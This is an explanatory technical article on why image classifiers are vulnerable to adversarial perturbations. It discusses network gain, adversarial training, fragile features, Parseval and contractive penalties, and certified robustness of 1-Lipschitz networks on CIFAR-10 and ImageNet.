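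How much the slope changes along a path is a better test of whether a network is close to linear there than the number of regions the path crosses. In the proofs for random networks, a step can cross many regions while the gradient hardly changes, because each crossing switches only one of a great many units. AlexNet was not close to linear in Zou and colleagues' attack, because the gain fell sharply along the path.

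Some theorems cover trained networks, but only under restrictive conditions. Geuchen and colleagues cite a proof that adversarial examples exist after "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close to their random starting values. They also cite results for networks with one hidden layer, where gradient-based training favours solutions that have adversarial examples despite large margins on the training data.

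Training can also add growth that the random network lacked. Geuchen and colleagues describe a theorem for a broad class of models, including neural networks. A model in this class that fits its training data perfectly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has far more parameters than it needs to fit the data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that larger models are robust, and it doesn't apply if the fit is only approximate. Khromov and Singh measured a higher gain after training, so the same network can have a high gain and also accumulate small changes across many inputs.

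## Adversarially trained networks: whether lower gain explains robustness

The theorems about random weights don't explain what makes a trained network easy to fool. To study this, researchers have trained networks to resist attacks and measured what changes inside them. If amplification is the cause, resistant networks should have lower gain near real images, and lowering that gain by other means should also make a network resistant. Both predictions held in tests on CIFAR-10, although the gain at the image itself can be misleading.

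### Training on the worst nearby input

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training first replaces each image with the worst version of it within a permitted distance ε:

minimise over the weights: the average over images x of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack approximates it. The usual attack, projected gradient ascent, takes several small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The attack may miss the worst perturbation, so training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out, and does not guarantee robustness.

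With two classes, a short calculation shows why this training penalises gain. Let m be the score of the correct class minus the other score, and g the gradient of m at the image. The standard loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), rises as m falls, so the attacker wants m to be as small as possible. To first order, a perturbation δ changes m by g·δ, and the worst δ of length ε points directly against g. It lowers m to

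m − ε‖g‖.

Training can therefore reduce the loss by increasing the margin m or by reducing ‖g‖, the gain of the margin near the image. If m is 2 and ε is 0.5, raising ‖g‖ from 3 to 5 lowers the worst-case margin from 0.5 to −0.5, and the attack succeeds. Since g equals Jᵀ(1, −1), where J is the Jacobian of the two scores, ‖g‖ is at most √2 times the largest singular value of J.

### A penalty on the largest singular value

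Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proved a more direct link in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. In their version of adversarial training, the attacker tries to move the network's scores as far as possible from those for the original image. Close to the image, where a ReLU network is linear, the largest possible movement is ε times the largest singular value of J. Adversarial training is then the same as ordinary training with a penalty on that singular value at each training image.

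The equivalence is exact only if the whole permitted region lies inside one linear region of the network and the attack takes very large steps before it returns to the edge of the permitted region. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual classification loss. If the limit is on the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the change, the singular value is replaced by a different measure of gain, which is NP-hard to compute exactly.

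The proof also shows why attacks need several steps. Each step multiplies the current direction by J and then by Jᵀ, which is the power method for finding a matrix's largest singular value. The component along each singular direction is therefore multiplied by the square of its singular value. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 2 and the two components start equal, their ratio is 9 to 4 after one step and about 58 to 1 after five. Roth and colleagues therefore expect training against one-step attacks, or penalising only the gradient of the loss, to protect poorly against attacks with many steps. They also expect a penalty on all the singular values together, which corresponds to typical gain, to work less well than a penalty on the largest.

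### Measurements on CIFAR-10

To test the link, Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation in four ways. They set the attack's length to 1.75, the smallest value at which almost every attack on the ordinary network succeeded. They then chose the strength of each penalty so that accuracy on unaltered images was about the same as with adversarial training.

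| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Singular values near test images | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | High | Very low |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | Much lower | Much higher |
| Penalty on the Jacobian at each image | 84.6% | Much lower | Same as adversarial |
| Penalty on each layer's spectral norm | 81.5% | Almost unchanged | Little better than ordinary |

Successful perturbations pointed mostly along the directions with the largest singular values, although less so as the perturbations grew longer. In a larger residual network, the Jacobian penalty again matched adversarial training, with accuracies on unaltered images of 91.3% and 91.8%.

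The third row of the table is the best evidence for the amplification account, because penalising gain produced the same robustness as training on attacked images. But the two methods are similar. For numerical stability, Roth and colleagues preferred to penalise the change in the scores after a full step in the most-stretched direction, and they used the same step length as the attack, 1.75. The result therefore supports lower gain over the attack's whole distance as the explanation for robustness, but doesn't isolate the effect of the slope at the image. The singular values also leave out the network's last layer, so they can't be compared directly with the margins.

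The last row shows that a penalty on the layer-product bound can achieve little. Roth and colleagues explain that such a penalty acts on all of input space, including regions that contain no images. Batch normalisation may also have contributed to the weak result, since the penalty covers only the weight matrices.

### High gain at the boundary between classes

A good classifier can't have low gain everywhere, because its scores have to change somewhere between classes. Roth and colleagues describe the ideal robust classifier as almost constant within each class, with sharp transitions between classes. Such a classifier would have a large Lipschitz constant but a gain close to zero near the images.

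Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, mapped where in input space the gain is high. They used the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, a measure from the study of chaotic systems. It is the natural logarithm of the Jacobian's largest singular value, divided by the number of layers. For example, a gain of 216 over three layers, or a factor of 6 per layer, gives an exponent of about 1.79. A negative exponent means every small change shrinks.

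They first trained networks on 40,000 points in a plane, with a circle separating the two classes. In deep, narrow networks, the exponent was high in a band along the circle, and the most-stretched direction was perpendicular to it. Adding layers sharpened the band, but the total gain there eventually stopped growing. The network only has to amplify the small gap between neighbouring points of opposite classes to an output difference of about one, so the gain it needs depends on how closely the points are packed. The second singular value kept shrinking with depth, so the amplification was confined to the direction across the boundary.

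A network trained on MNIST, with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each, showed a similar pattern. The exponent was small or negative for typical digits and higher between the groups of digits. Images with higher exponents were misclassified more often. When an attack gradually changed a 9 into a 4, the exponent started low, rose near the decision boundary and fell again on the other side.

These maps suggest that high gain becomes a weakness when it lies too close to the images, but they don't establish this for ReLU networks, because Storm and colleagues used tanh, a smooth activation function. The bands also faded as the layers became wider. In very wide networks, the hidden layers spread the inputs over so many dimensions that training the output layer alone can separate the classes. Storm and colleagues suggest that this difference between narrow and wide networks may affect how easy they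 are to attack, but they didn't compare robustness across widths.

### When a small gradient misleads

The first-order calculation assumes that the slope at the image continues over the whole distance ε. A ReLU network can break this assumption with a single unit. Suppose that moving a distance t in some direction changes the margin to

m(t) = 1 − 20 · ReLU(t − 0.1).

The margin starts to fall at t = 0.1 and reaches zero at t = 0.15. Its slope at the image, where t = 0, is exactly zero, so the first-order estimate is that no step in this direction changes the answer. A penalty on the slope at the image would therefore not reduce this weakness.

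Roth and colleagues saw this kind of bending in trained networks. In the ordinary network, the largest singular value rose with distance from the test images, but in the adversarially trained network it stayed low over the distance used in training. Within this distance, the adversarially trained network was also much closer to linear, and fewer of its ReLUs switched on or off. Far from any image, adversarial training had no effect on how often the ReLUs switched. Zou and colleagues had seen the gain in AlexNet fall with distance from an image, so the gain at an image can underestimate or overestimate the gain nearby.

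Bending can also make adversarial training fail, because the perturbation from a one-step attack may be harmless while a different one of the same size still works. Training against one-step attacks can then suddenly stop giving protection, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports this failure in a 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With each colour value allowed to change by 2/255, a network trained against the one-step attack classified 74.72% of attacked images correctly. With a limit of 12/255, it classified 80.23% of unaltered images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. At the same limit, networks trained with two modified one-step methods classified about 30% and 32% of attacked images correctly.

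Measured robustness also depends on the attack, since a gradient attack may fail simply because its gradient is poor. In the same experiments, one network trained for a limit of 8/255 scored 51.31% against a 50-step gradient attack and 42.43% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed the main rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function of the image, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if that correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation, and fragile otherwise. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using fragile features that predict the label well. On this account, an adversarial perturbation replaces the fragile features of one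 class with those of another.

Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain real information about the classes:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

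When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% after normal training. If the perturbations had depended only on accidents in the first network's weights, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%. In a harder version, all images of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify normal images. The new network still reached 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% in the harder version.

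The harder version also answers the objection that the network could be learning from faint traces of the new class's robust features. With random labels, an altered image may contain such traces, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh that obtained a small amount of accuracy from them. When every dog is labeled "cat", however, the network learns to associate the robust features of dogs with the wrong class, which should lower its accuracy on the real test set.

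In a second experiment, they built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robustness, even though it was not trained on adversarial examples. This account also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Of five architectures trained on the mislabelled images, those that learned more from them were also easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network.

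Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to weaknesses specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account more broadly, arguing that if fragile features were as useful as ordinary ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

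### Which directions a network amplifies

Relying on fragile features is compatible with amplifying small input changes, as a simple model from Ilyas and colleagues shows. In the model, two classes have normally distributed inputs with opposite means, and the best classifier weights each independent input by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one class has means of 1 and 0.1 for two inputs, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40. The second input differs little between the classes, but it varies so little within each class that it predicts the class better, and the classifier has to magnify it to use it.

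An example at the class mean has a score of 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and lowering its second input by 0.125 brings the score to zero. If the classifier used only the first input, that input would have to fall by 1 to bring the score to zero, but accuracy would be 84.1% instead of 98.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training in this model has the same effect as treating the data as more variable along narrow directions than they are. In their formula, the parameter 1/λ increases with the size of the permitted perturbation. When 1/λ is 0.1, both weights in the example are about 0.85. The distance from the class mean to the boundary rises from 0.125 to 0.77, and accuracy falls to about 86%.

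In this model, the fragile feature determines which direction has a high gain, and the high gain makes a small change in that direction effective. Adversarial bugs also involve amplification, but of directions that carry no information about the class. The two accounts differ more in how a remedy should affect accuracy. Lowering the gain of useful directions should reduce accuracy, whereas removing a bug need not.

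*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 adversarially robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. Fragile features may explain only part of this gap, because adversarial training is also a harder optimisation problem. Robustness also need not reduce accuracy in every task. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

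### Depth and width during adversarial training

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, analysed how adversarial training starts to change a wide random network. They derived upper bounds on how much a permitted perturbation can change the outputs, and their simulations came close to these bounds. They found that adversarial training strongly shrinks the weights, and does so faster than ordinary weight decay.

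In a deep network, this shrinkage of the weights can prevent training. A plain network trains well when each layer preserves the typical size of the gradient, and careful starting weights can ensure this for ordinary training. If shrinking weights lower the factor per layer from 1 to 0.95, the gradient falls to about 8% of its size over 50 layers. Kumano and colleagues proved that, for this reason, deep, narrow networks without residual connections generally can't be trained adversarially, whatever the starting weights. Residual connections remove the problem because they let the gradient bypass the layers.

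They also tracked capacity, a measure of how complicated a function the network can represent. After t training steps, the capacity of a network with L layers of width N scales as L − tL²/N. Doubling the depth doubles the initial capacity but makes it fall four times as fast, while doubling the width halves the rate of loss. They validated the theory only for early training, but in their experiments width also had a strong effect on robustness after full training. Apart from any effect on fragile features, weights that amplify less can therefore also make the network less expressive and harder to train.

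### The best tested accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack but ranks networks by their accuracy under the most effective known attack, which can be lower. On CIFAR-10, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8/255, the top network correctly classifies 73.71% of attacked images and 93.68% of unaltered ones. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

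Bunzel instead reports a record of 75.28% for the same network with an operation called MeanSparse added, which removes small variations in the signals around their mean. This flattens parts of the function and can leave an attack without a useful gradient. When the attack uses an approximate gradient for this operation, accuracy falls to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's, so RobustBench ranks the modified network second.

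Achieving this robustness took a lot of data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images. Their largest training run processed 500 million samples and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Each training step needs about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one because it runs a ten-step attack on each training image it uses.

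Curves fitted to many smaller adversarial training runs predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance with this kind of training would take about 10³⁰ operations, though more efficient methods could lower that figure.

Part of the remaining gap is unrelated to excessive gain. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy is 79.49%. If people correctly classified every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau.

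## Deep Contractive and Parseval networks: penalties on amplification

Adversarial training lowers a network's gain near the training images, but it has to run an attack at every step. Penalising the gain directly requires no attack, and Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the bound on each layer's gain in 2013. Attackers needed larger perturbations to fool the first networks trained this way, but the penalties did not guarantee that small perturbations were harmless. A strict limit on every layer's gain does give a guarantee, but a plain ReLU network under such a limit cannot compute even the absolute value function at the full slope the limit allows.

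### Cleaning the image first

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) first tried to remove perturbations before they reached the classifier. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input after passing it through a narrower layer, to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals and leave ordinary digits unchanged. It lowered the error on adversarial test images from almost 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when trained on adversarial examples made for a different classifier. A denoising autoencoder, trained only to remove random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, lowered it to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

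However, an autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer network, and an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the combined networks, they needed about half as much distortion as they had needed to fool the classifiers alone. The table gives the average distortion of the adversarial examples, and its last column gives the results for their later penalty.

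| MNIST classifier | Original | With autoencoder | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Classifier on autoencoder features | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

If distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, as in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, adding the autoencoder reduced the length of the perturbation needed to fool the first network from about 2.4 to 1.4. The autoencoder had learned to undo one set of perturbations, but its training did not limit how the combined network responded to others. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder had more blind spots because it was trained without information about the classification task. They concluded that the whole network should be trained together.

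### The contractive penalty

Their Deep Contractive Network adds a penalty on the Jacobian to the usual loss. Ideally, the training loss for each image would be

loss + λ‖∂y/∂x‖,

where ∂y/∂x is the Jacobian of the whole network, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because this was expensive to compute, Gu and Rigazio penalised each layer's own Jacobian instead:

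loss + λ₁‖∂h₁/∂x‖ + λ₂‖∂h₂/∂h₁‖ + …,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian consists of the weights of the active units, with zeros for the rest. The penalty therefore resembles the weight decay that Ye and colleagues used in their digit classifier, but it applies only to units that are active for the image.

With the penalty, fooling the network took 8 to 27% more distortion, and the error on unaltered digits rose by at most half a percentage point. The attack still succeeded on every image.

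The improvement may be modest partly because the penalty measures typical gain, which can fall a lot while the largest singular value stays the same. Suppose a Jacobian has one singular value of 3 and 99 singular values of 1. Halving the 99 smaller values lowers the sum of all 100 squared values from 108 to about 34, but an attacker can still use the direction with a gain of 3.

Training with random noise gave similar results, as one would expect if the penalty mainly lowers typical gain. For the network with 200 units per layer, noise on the input raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, and noise on every layer raised it to 0.099. The penalty gave 0.102 alone and 0.108 with input noise. Gu and Rigazio point out that training with very weak input noise is equivalent to using the ideal penalty but needs many more passes through the data.

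### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) tried to control every singular value in *Parseval Networks*. For each weight matrix W, they penalise

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero only if the columns of W are perpendicular and have length one, in which case W preserves every length. A matrix with fewer rows than columns cannot achieve this, but its rows can be perpendicular and of length one. Such a matrix preserves changes that lie in the space spanned by its rows and deletes changes perpendicular to it, as Luo and colleagues show. Its largest gain is therefore still one.

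After each ordinary training update, Cisse and colleagues take one small step that lowers the penalty:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values slightly above one shrink and values below one grow. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) note that with β = 0.5 this is one step of Björck orthonormalisation, an iterative method from 1971 that finds the nearest matrix whose singular values are all one. Three steps take a singular value of 1.2 to 0.936, then 0.994, then 0.99995.

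Parseval networks use a much smaller β, 0.0003 for CIFAR-10, so the first step lowers a singular value of 1.2 only to 1.1998. When a singular value is close to one, halving its excess over one takes about 1,150 updates, or roughly three passes through the CIFAR-10 training images in batches of 128. Meanwhile, the ordinary updates keep changing the weights. In a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, Cisse and colleagues found the singular values "tightly concentrated around 1", whereas ordinary training spread them widely. Anil and colleagues warn that the matrices can remain far from orthonormal when the loss gradients are large, and saw this in their MNIST experiments.

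Residual connections can amplify a change even when each block has a gain of at most one. Adding a block's output to its input can double the change, so ten such blocks could enlarge it 1,024-fold. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average of the two, using learned weights that can't be negative and must add up to one, so the average can't enlarge a change. In convolutional layers, filter positions overlap, and a one-dimensional filter of width 3 uses each input value three times. Cisse and colleagues divide its output by √3 to compensate. The last layer has ordinary weight decay instead of the Parseval penalty.

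### Accuracy under a one-step attack

Cisse and colleagues tested wide residual networks with the fast gradient sign method. The table shows percentage accuracy, first for the ordinary network and then for the Parseval network. The last two columns give the perturbation's length as an approximate share of the image's length.

| Data and training | Unaltered | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.63 → 96.28 | 76.62 → 81.76 | 67.21 → 69.10 |
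| CIFAR-100 | 79.70 → 80.72 | 44.62 → 55.41 | 34.49 → 41.19 |
| SVHN | 98.38 → 98.13 | 92.71 → 93.55 | 88.11 → 88.47 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 95.49 → 96.08 | 86.75 → 86.89 | 84.87 → 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 79.23 → 80.19 | 56.71 → 58.86 | 51.78 → 39.56 |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval networks did better under attack than ordinary networks on all three datasets. The weighted averages contributed to this improvement. A network with near-orthonormal matrices but ordinary residual sums reached only 61.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the larger perturbation, less than the ordinary network. Combining Parseval and adversarial training helped little on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points under the larger perturbation.

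These results come from a weak, one-step attack, so the networks may be much less robust than they appear. The spectral-norm penalty that Roth and colleagues tested gave little protection against multi-step attacks. Batch normalisation also complicates the comparison, because the ordinary networks used it. If the Parseval networks did too, their penalty left out part of the gain. If they didn't, some of their advantage may come from not using it.

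Keeping singular values near one helped the Parseval network resist the attack without discarding most of the differences between images, a benefit that accuracy alone doesn't measure. In the fourth layer of the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, 99% of the variation in the Parseval network's signals was spread over 56% of the available dimensions, compared with 0.4% in an adversarially trained network of about equal robustness.

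### Why a penalty is not a proof

When only a penalty enforces a limit, training can exceed that limit if doing so lowers the rest of the loss enough. Suppose each ordinary update raises a singular value by 0.00007. With β = 0.0003, the Parseval correction cancels this increase only once the singular value reaches 1.1. If 28 layers each had a gain of 1.1, the layer-product bound would be about 14.

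A guarantee requires comparing the trained network's layer-product bound with its margins. Cisse and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certified radii. The contractive penalty is even further from a guarantee because it applies only to the Jacobians at the training images, and the gain can be high a short distance away.

Brau and colleagues emphasise that robustness is separate from proof of robustness. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. For a linear classifier with small margins, one can prove exactly the radius within which no change to the input alters the prediction, but that radius is very small.

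### What a strict limit costs

One way to obtain a proof is to force every layer's spectral norm to be at most one, for example with exactly orthogonal layers, but this can prevent a network from fitting its data. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) studied this problem in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*.

They first showed that a limit on gain can be compatible with strong guarantees. If every image is more than a distance c from all images of other classes, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies every image correctly and gives the same answer for all inputs within c/2 of it. For 95% of images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.06 away on MNIST and 4.58 away on CIFAR-10, so the distances between classes allow radii of about 2.0 and 2.3 for those images. However, the function in the proof would probably classify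 new images poorly.

Huster and colleagues then trained networks on MNIST with a penalty on the product of the layers' norms, but the guarantees were much weaker than this theoretical limit. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images and eventually stopped improving the guarantees. The same pattern appeared on the training images, which suggests that the networks were too restricted to fit them well. Adding layers helped only slightly.

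The absolute value of a single number shows why. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first matrix turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each matrix has a spectral norm of √2, so the layer-product bound is 2, although |x| never enlarges a distance. Dividing both matrices by √2 satisfies the limit, but the network then computes |x|/2. For any x, one of the two units is off, so the ReLU discards half of the vector's squared length.

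Huster and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of the layers does better if the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most one. For each signal, they track the sum of all changes in its slope as x moves along the number line, plus the size of its slope at each end.

1. A straight line with slope 1 has a total of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.
2. A ReLU never raises the total. For example, the slope of ReLU(x) changes from 0 to 1, which gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.
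3. A unit in the next layer forms a weighted sum of such signals. Because the absolute weights add up to at most one, its total can't exceed 2 either.
4. The same holds at every later layer, so depth doesn't help.
5. The slope of |x| changes from −1 to 1, so its total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Such a network can therefore produce |x|/2 but cannot come arbitrarily close to |x|. The total grows each time a function switches between rising and falling, so functions that do so repeatedly need an even higher bound.

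This proof limits the sum of the absolute weights in each row, not the spectral norm. Huster and colleagues extend it to the spectral norm by assuming that the spectral norm never exceeds the largest of these sums. That assumption fails for the first matrix of their own example, where the absolute weights in each row sum to 1 but the spectral norm is √2.

Anil and colleagues give a proof that does cover spectral norms. If no layer can enlarge a change, the network can have a slope of 1 or −1 only if no layer shrinks the gradient on its way back from the output. The last layer's weight vector has length at most one, and an inactive ReLU would shorten it by removing its unit's weight, so every unit that affects the output must be active. If the slope is 1 or −1 almost everywhere, these units are active almost everywhere, so their ReLUs have no effect and the last two weight matrices act as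 a single matrix. Repeating the argument back to the input shows that the whole network computes a straight line, so it cannot compute |x|.

*Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) shows more precisely that a ReLU network with this limit on each layer can have full slope on at most one of its linear pieces. So it can't represent a score that rises at full slope, levels off and then falls at full slope. For a classifier, a lower slope means smaller margins and therefore smaller certified radii.

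### Sorting instead of discarding

Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so a small change keeps its length. With groups of two, the calculation for |x| becomes

(x/√2, −x/√2) → (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2) → |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

The first matrix is the same as before, but the sorting step keeps the negative value that the ReLU would have set to zero. The last layer subtracts that value, which restores the missing half. No layer has a spectral norm above one.

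To test this on harder functions, Anil and colleagues trained networks to approximate cones with a slope of one, where a perfect network would score 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks reached 0.49, networks that sort activations in pairs reached 0.88, and networks that sort a whole layer at once reached 1.00. They also trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a permitted gain of 10, but the highest gain they measured was about 8. Under tight limits, up to about 10% of the ReLUs were always active, so they acted linearly.

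Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but their proof assumes limits on row sums after the first layer. They left open whether the result holds when spectral norms are limited instead. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proves that networks that sort in pairs cannot exactly represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function, even when the function has one input. Neumayer and colleagues showed that activation functions with three learned linear pieces are at least as expressive as sorting when spectral norms are limited.

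### ReLU networks that keep the full slope

The obstacle is the limit on each layer, not the ReLU. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves that ReLU networks with one hidden layer can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function if only the network as a whole, and not each layer, must be 1-Lipschitz. But checking whether a network meets that condition is NP-hard in general, so the theorem alone gives no practical way to build such networks.

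A tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant can make these penalties less restrictive. Two units with exactly opposite inputs, such as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), can't both be active, so in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) never count both together when they calculate a layer's norm. This lowers the bound for |x| from 2 to 1. They also describe a tent-shaped function that stays the same when a network applies it repeatedly. For ten copies in a row, the ordinary layer-product bound is 1,024, but both the new bound and the true Lipschitz constant are 1. They proved that, with this bound and the width held fixed, deeper ReLU networks can approximate sufficiently smooth functions as closely as desired.

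Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) changed the layer instead. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, they study residual layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b),

where W has a spectral norm of at most one and τ lies between 0 and 2. Near any input, the layer's Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where D keeps the active units and removes the others. This matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between 1 − τ and 1. None is larger than one in size, so the layer never enlarges a distance.

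With a single input, W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x + 2ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. For x = −3, it gives −3 + 6 = 3. This is consistent with the proof by Anil and colleagues, because the residual connection carries the part of the signal that a plain ReLU layer would lose. The weighted average in a Parseval network can't compute |x| for a single input unless its direct path has zero weight. That path always has a slope of +1, which keeps the average from reaching the slope of −1 that |x| has for negative inputs.

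Given two inputs, such a layer can also output the larger and the smaller value, as sorting in pairs does. Murari and colleagues use this to prove that their networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a compact set, such as the set of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The proof writes a function made of flat pieces as a maximum of minimums of linear functions. The first matrix computes all the linear functions at once, and the residual layers then take the minimums and the maximum.

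This first matrix can have a spectral norm well above one, even if the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. Murari and colleagues therefore give a second construction in which every layer has an explicit limit. It computes the linear functions one at a time and carries a copy of the input through the layers. Each layer needs only three more units than the network has inputs, but the number of layers can grow indefinitely.

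The theorem doesn't cover the networks that others had already built from these residual layers. Those networks limit the norm of the first matrix to one, and Murari and colleagues say their theory can't show whether such networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

These results also only partly cover classifiers with many classes, which need a score for each class. Murari and colleagues extend their first result to several outputs, but the approximating networks may then have a Lipschitz constant above one. Using a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class would avoid this, but the difference between two scores could then change by up to twice the length of the perturbation, so the certified radius would be the margin divided by 2 instead of √2.

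The theorem also gives no upper bound on the number of layers needed for a given accuracy, and it doesn't show that training can find suitable weights. Even a network that fits every training image with a large certified radius might classify new images poorly, like the function that Huster and colleagues constructed.

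## 1-Lipschitz networks: guaranteed radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The theorems of Murari and colleagues show that suitable 1-Lipschitz networks exist, but not that training can find them. Since 2019, researchers have trained such networks on photographs, with steadily better results. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest accuracies so far for this kind of network. Its largest model classifies 57.0% of ImageNet test images correctly. For 41.2% of the images, the answer is correct and provably stays the same under any change of length up to 36/255, or about 0.14. The proof for each image takes a single pass through the network.

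### From margin to radius

Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant L and an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image.

1. The list of scores changes by a vector Δ, whose length is at most L‖δ‖.
2. The margin shrinks fastest, for a given length of Δ, when the predicted class loses exactly as much as a rival gains and no other score moves.
3. If both scores move by a, then Δ has length √(a² + a²) = √2·a, and the margin shrinks by 2a. That is √2 times the length of Δ.
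4. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the margin divided by √2·L.

Luo and colleagues trace this formula to a 2018 paper by Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama. Brau and colleagues give versions for other measures of length. For example, √2 becomes 2 if the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel value.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image, and their example shows why a large margin alone guarantees little. The ordinary ResNet-56 starts with a margin of 10.2 but loses it within a distance of about 0.07, so the margin falls by about 146 per unit of distance. Since the margin can fall by at most √2·L per unit, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, L must be at least 103. Dividing all the network's scores by 103 would leave a margin of only 0.10. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin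 of 0.34, which gives a certified radius of 0.34/√2, or 0.24. No method could certify a radius above about 0.07 for the ResNet-56 on this image, and its layer-product bound would give a radius close to zero.

A certificate guarantees that a network's answer stays the same within the certified radius, but that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. This is a lower bound on the share that the network classifies correctly under every attack up to that size.

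The usual radii for CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each. These radii are small compared with the roughly 2.3 that most CIFAR-10 images would allow, based on the distances between classes that Huster and colleagues measured.

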